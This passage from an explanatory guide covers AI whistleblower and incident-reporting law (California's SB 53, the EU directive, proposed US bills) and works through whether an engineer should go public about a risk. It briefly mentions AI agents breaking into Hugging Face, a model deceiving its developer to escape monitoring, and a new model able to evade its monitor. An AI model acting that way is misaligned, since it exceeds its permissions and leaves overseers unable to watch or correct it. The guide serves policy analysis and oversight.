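| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channels, public authorities and, under conditions, the public |
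| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" that results from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

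That rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Without documents, outsiders can't tell which account is true, and a court may struggle to.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with its directors every quarter. An executive who puts a release date ahead of a safety test therefore can't easily keep a complaint about it from the board.

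SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, says it is unclear which employees count as "responsible" for the risk of incidents. A broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of a safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes to the bill narrowed who qualifies.

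SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI objects that an employee who expects 49 deaths has no protection, whereas New York's law covers serious harm to even one person. Human extinction would exceed SB 53's casualty threshold, but an employee worried about it would have difficulty showing that the risk is "foreseeable and material" and would come from a single incident, since people might lose control of AI gradually.

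An employee who is unsure of their status may be safer reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Any employee can report a breach of these rules to the government under California's general whistleblower law. The law therefore protects more employees when they report that the company skipped a test its framework promised than when they report that it is building something dangerous, and officials can check the first claim more easily. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's own lawsuit is the greater deterrent.

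None of the American provisions in the table protects a disclosure to a journalist, but the EU's whistleblower directive sometimes does. It protects someone who goes public if official reports have brought no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public. It also gives some protection to relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI considers such protection important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

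The directive covers breaches of EU law, which since August 2026 have included breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control, and an employee could use the directive to report a developer that fails to do so. It applies only to people whose work falls under the law of an EU country, so an engineer in San Francisco probably can't rely on it. Google DeepMind's staff in London come under a separate British law, which covers dangers to anyone's health or safety as well as illegal conduct.

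US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Anyone hoping to rely on these protections can ask a lawyer whether the final bill includes them.

The bill would protect employees who report dangers, even when those dangers are not illegal, and contracts could not remove this protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but list several weaknesses. An employee reporting a danger would have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase that federal whistleblower law has never used. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, most outside evaluators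 and all disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues want it to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

Small gaps like this can make a law ineffective. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. According to Gitau and colleagues, two senators, including Grassley, complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings of the law had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of the employees in those cases worked for a subsidiary rather than the parent company. An evaluator who finds a problem in a developer's model is in a similar position today because the evaluator works for a different organization.

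### Incident reports and who reads them

Whistleblower laws help people report what a company would rather hide, while incident-reporting laws require the company itself to report it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting requirements for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

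SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen models or a loss of control, and harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The public learned about the most influential AI incident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI disclosed it. The break-in killed nobody and seems to have done far less than $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it, unless the agents' behaviour counted as the kind of deception the law covers.

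Companies also lack settled rules of their own. In September, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and that he wanted one. He said other developers had no such policy either.

The reports are also confidential. California exempts them from its public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. This resembles staged disclosure, except that the public never gets to read about a particular incident. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but an engineer can't assume the public will hear about an incident just because the company has reported it.

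It is also unclear what officials would do with a report. LawAI notes that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. No federal agency has established authority over these risks.

Several bills would change that. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June proposal to make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities before any harm occurs. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, would have set a national reporting standard but overridden the three states' laws. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* warned that a court might strike down the federal duties but leave the override in place, and then nobody would have to report anything.

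By early December Congress had three stronger proposals, none of which would override stricter state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. SAFE would also place government evaluators inside companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hardly any office now has both the expertise to understand a worried employee's warning and the power to act on it, and any of the three proposals would create one.

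### A worked decision

Suppose the engineer has found that a new model can evade its monitor. Managers have declined to delay the release, and the engineer is considering a newspaper interview. The figures that follow are invented.

The engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the interview leads to a response, such as mandatory outside testing, that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. The engineer also sees a 5 percent chance that it makes rivals speed up, which would add 2 points. The engineer will certainly lose access to decisions inside the company, and thinks this access would have cut the risk by 0.05 points.

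The expected benefit is 10 percent of 3 points, or 0.30 points. The expected harm from faster rivals is 5 percent of 2 points, or 0.10, and the lost access adds 0.05. The interview therefore cuts the risk by 0.15 points. It would break even if the chance of a response were 5 percent instead of 10.

Suppose the engineer also explains the evasion technique, revealing enough about how the model works to raise the chance of speeding up rivals from 5 to 30 percent. The expected harm from faster rivals grows to 0.60 points, and the interview now raises the overall risk by 0.35 points. To offset that, the chance of a response would have to be about 22 percent. If the engineer leaves out the technique, the account may be less convincing, but the interview is worthwhile again as long as the chance of a response stays above 5 percent. The engineer could also let an outside evaluator repeat the test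 and publicly confirm the result without describing the technique.

Every input is a guess, though some guesses are better than others.

| Input | Estimate | The interview does harm if it is | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a useful response | 10% | Below 5% | A few past warnings with unclear effects |
| Size of the cut in risk | 3 points | Below 1.5 points | Almost nothing |
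| Chance of speeding up rivals | 5% | Above 12.5% | Race models, and what the interview reveals |
| Harm from faster rivals | 2 points | Above 5 points | Almost nothing |
| Value of lost access | 0.05 points | Above 0.20 points | The engineer's own record of changing decisions |

Any one of these figures can be wrong by a factor of two without reversing the answer, but two errors together can reverse it. For example, if the chance of a response is 5 percent and the chance of speeding up rivals is 10 percent, the interview adds 0.10 percentage points of risk. The estimates also have to fit the engineer's other beliefs. An engineer who puts the total risk at 5 percent would have to think that a single response could remove more than half of it.

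With eight billion lives at stake, even a gain of 0.15 percentage points equals about 12 million expected deaths avoided. Numbers that large can make people feel obliged to act on a weak guess. The calculation is more useful for finding the input that matters most than for deciding a close case. Here, that input is whether the interview includes the technique.

It also compares the interview only with silence. Suppose the engineer could first report to a regulator, with a 4 percent chance of the same 3-point cut and no side effects. The report alone is worth 0.12 points. Reporting first, then giving the interview if the regulator does nothing, is worth about 0.26 points, compared with 0.15 for the interview alone. Delay may make a public response less useful, but going to the regulator first is still better as long as the later response would cut the risk by at least about 1.8 points. The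 regulator's inaction might also suggest that the evidence is weaker than the engineer thinks, which would make the interview less valuable.

The calculation leaves out the legal bills and the risks to the engineer's job and health. A person may reasonably refuse to accept these for a gain that rests on guesses. The engineer should have a lawyer read the contract before talking to a journalist.

### How disclosures go wrong

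Overclaiming usually happens when the evidence is turned into a headline. A range becomes a single figure, "could" becomes "will", and a result from one test becomes a statement about every model. One sign of overclaiming is that colleagues who share the concern won't put their names to the wording. The engineer can check a draft by underlining each claim that a hostile expert could disprove with the company's own data, then rewriting or removing it.

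A warning leaks a method if a competent reader could repeat the result from the text alone. Before publishing, the engineer should ask a trusted researcher what someone could build from the draft. A leak becomes apparent after publication, when readers discuss how the method works and hardly mention the danger, but by then it is too late. The researcher should also check screenshots and file names, because people often remove a technique from the prose and leave it in an attachment.

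A warning should include a request that names who has to act and by when. Without one, the speaker has no answer if an interviewer asks what should happen next or a sympathetic official asks for a draft bill. The request can be small, such as a test before release or an unredacted copy of a report for a parliamentary committee.

Indefinite delay is the hardest failure to notice because each postponement has a sensible reason, such as waiting for one more experiment, a calmer week or a new manager's opinion. The warning signs are that the engineer has moved the deadline more than once without new evidence, and raises the standard of proof whenever the evidence meets it. A colleague with a dated copy of the plan can ask at the deadline what has changed since the engineer wrote it.
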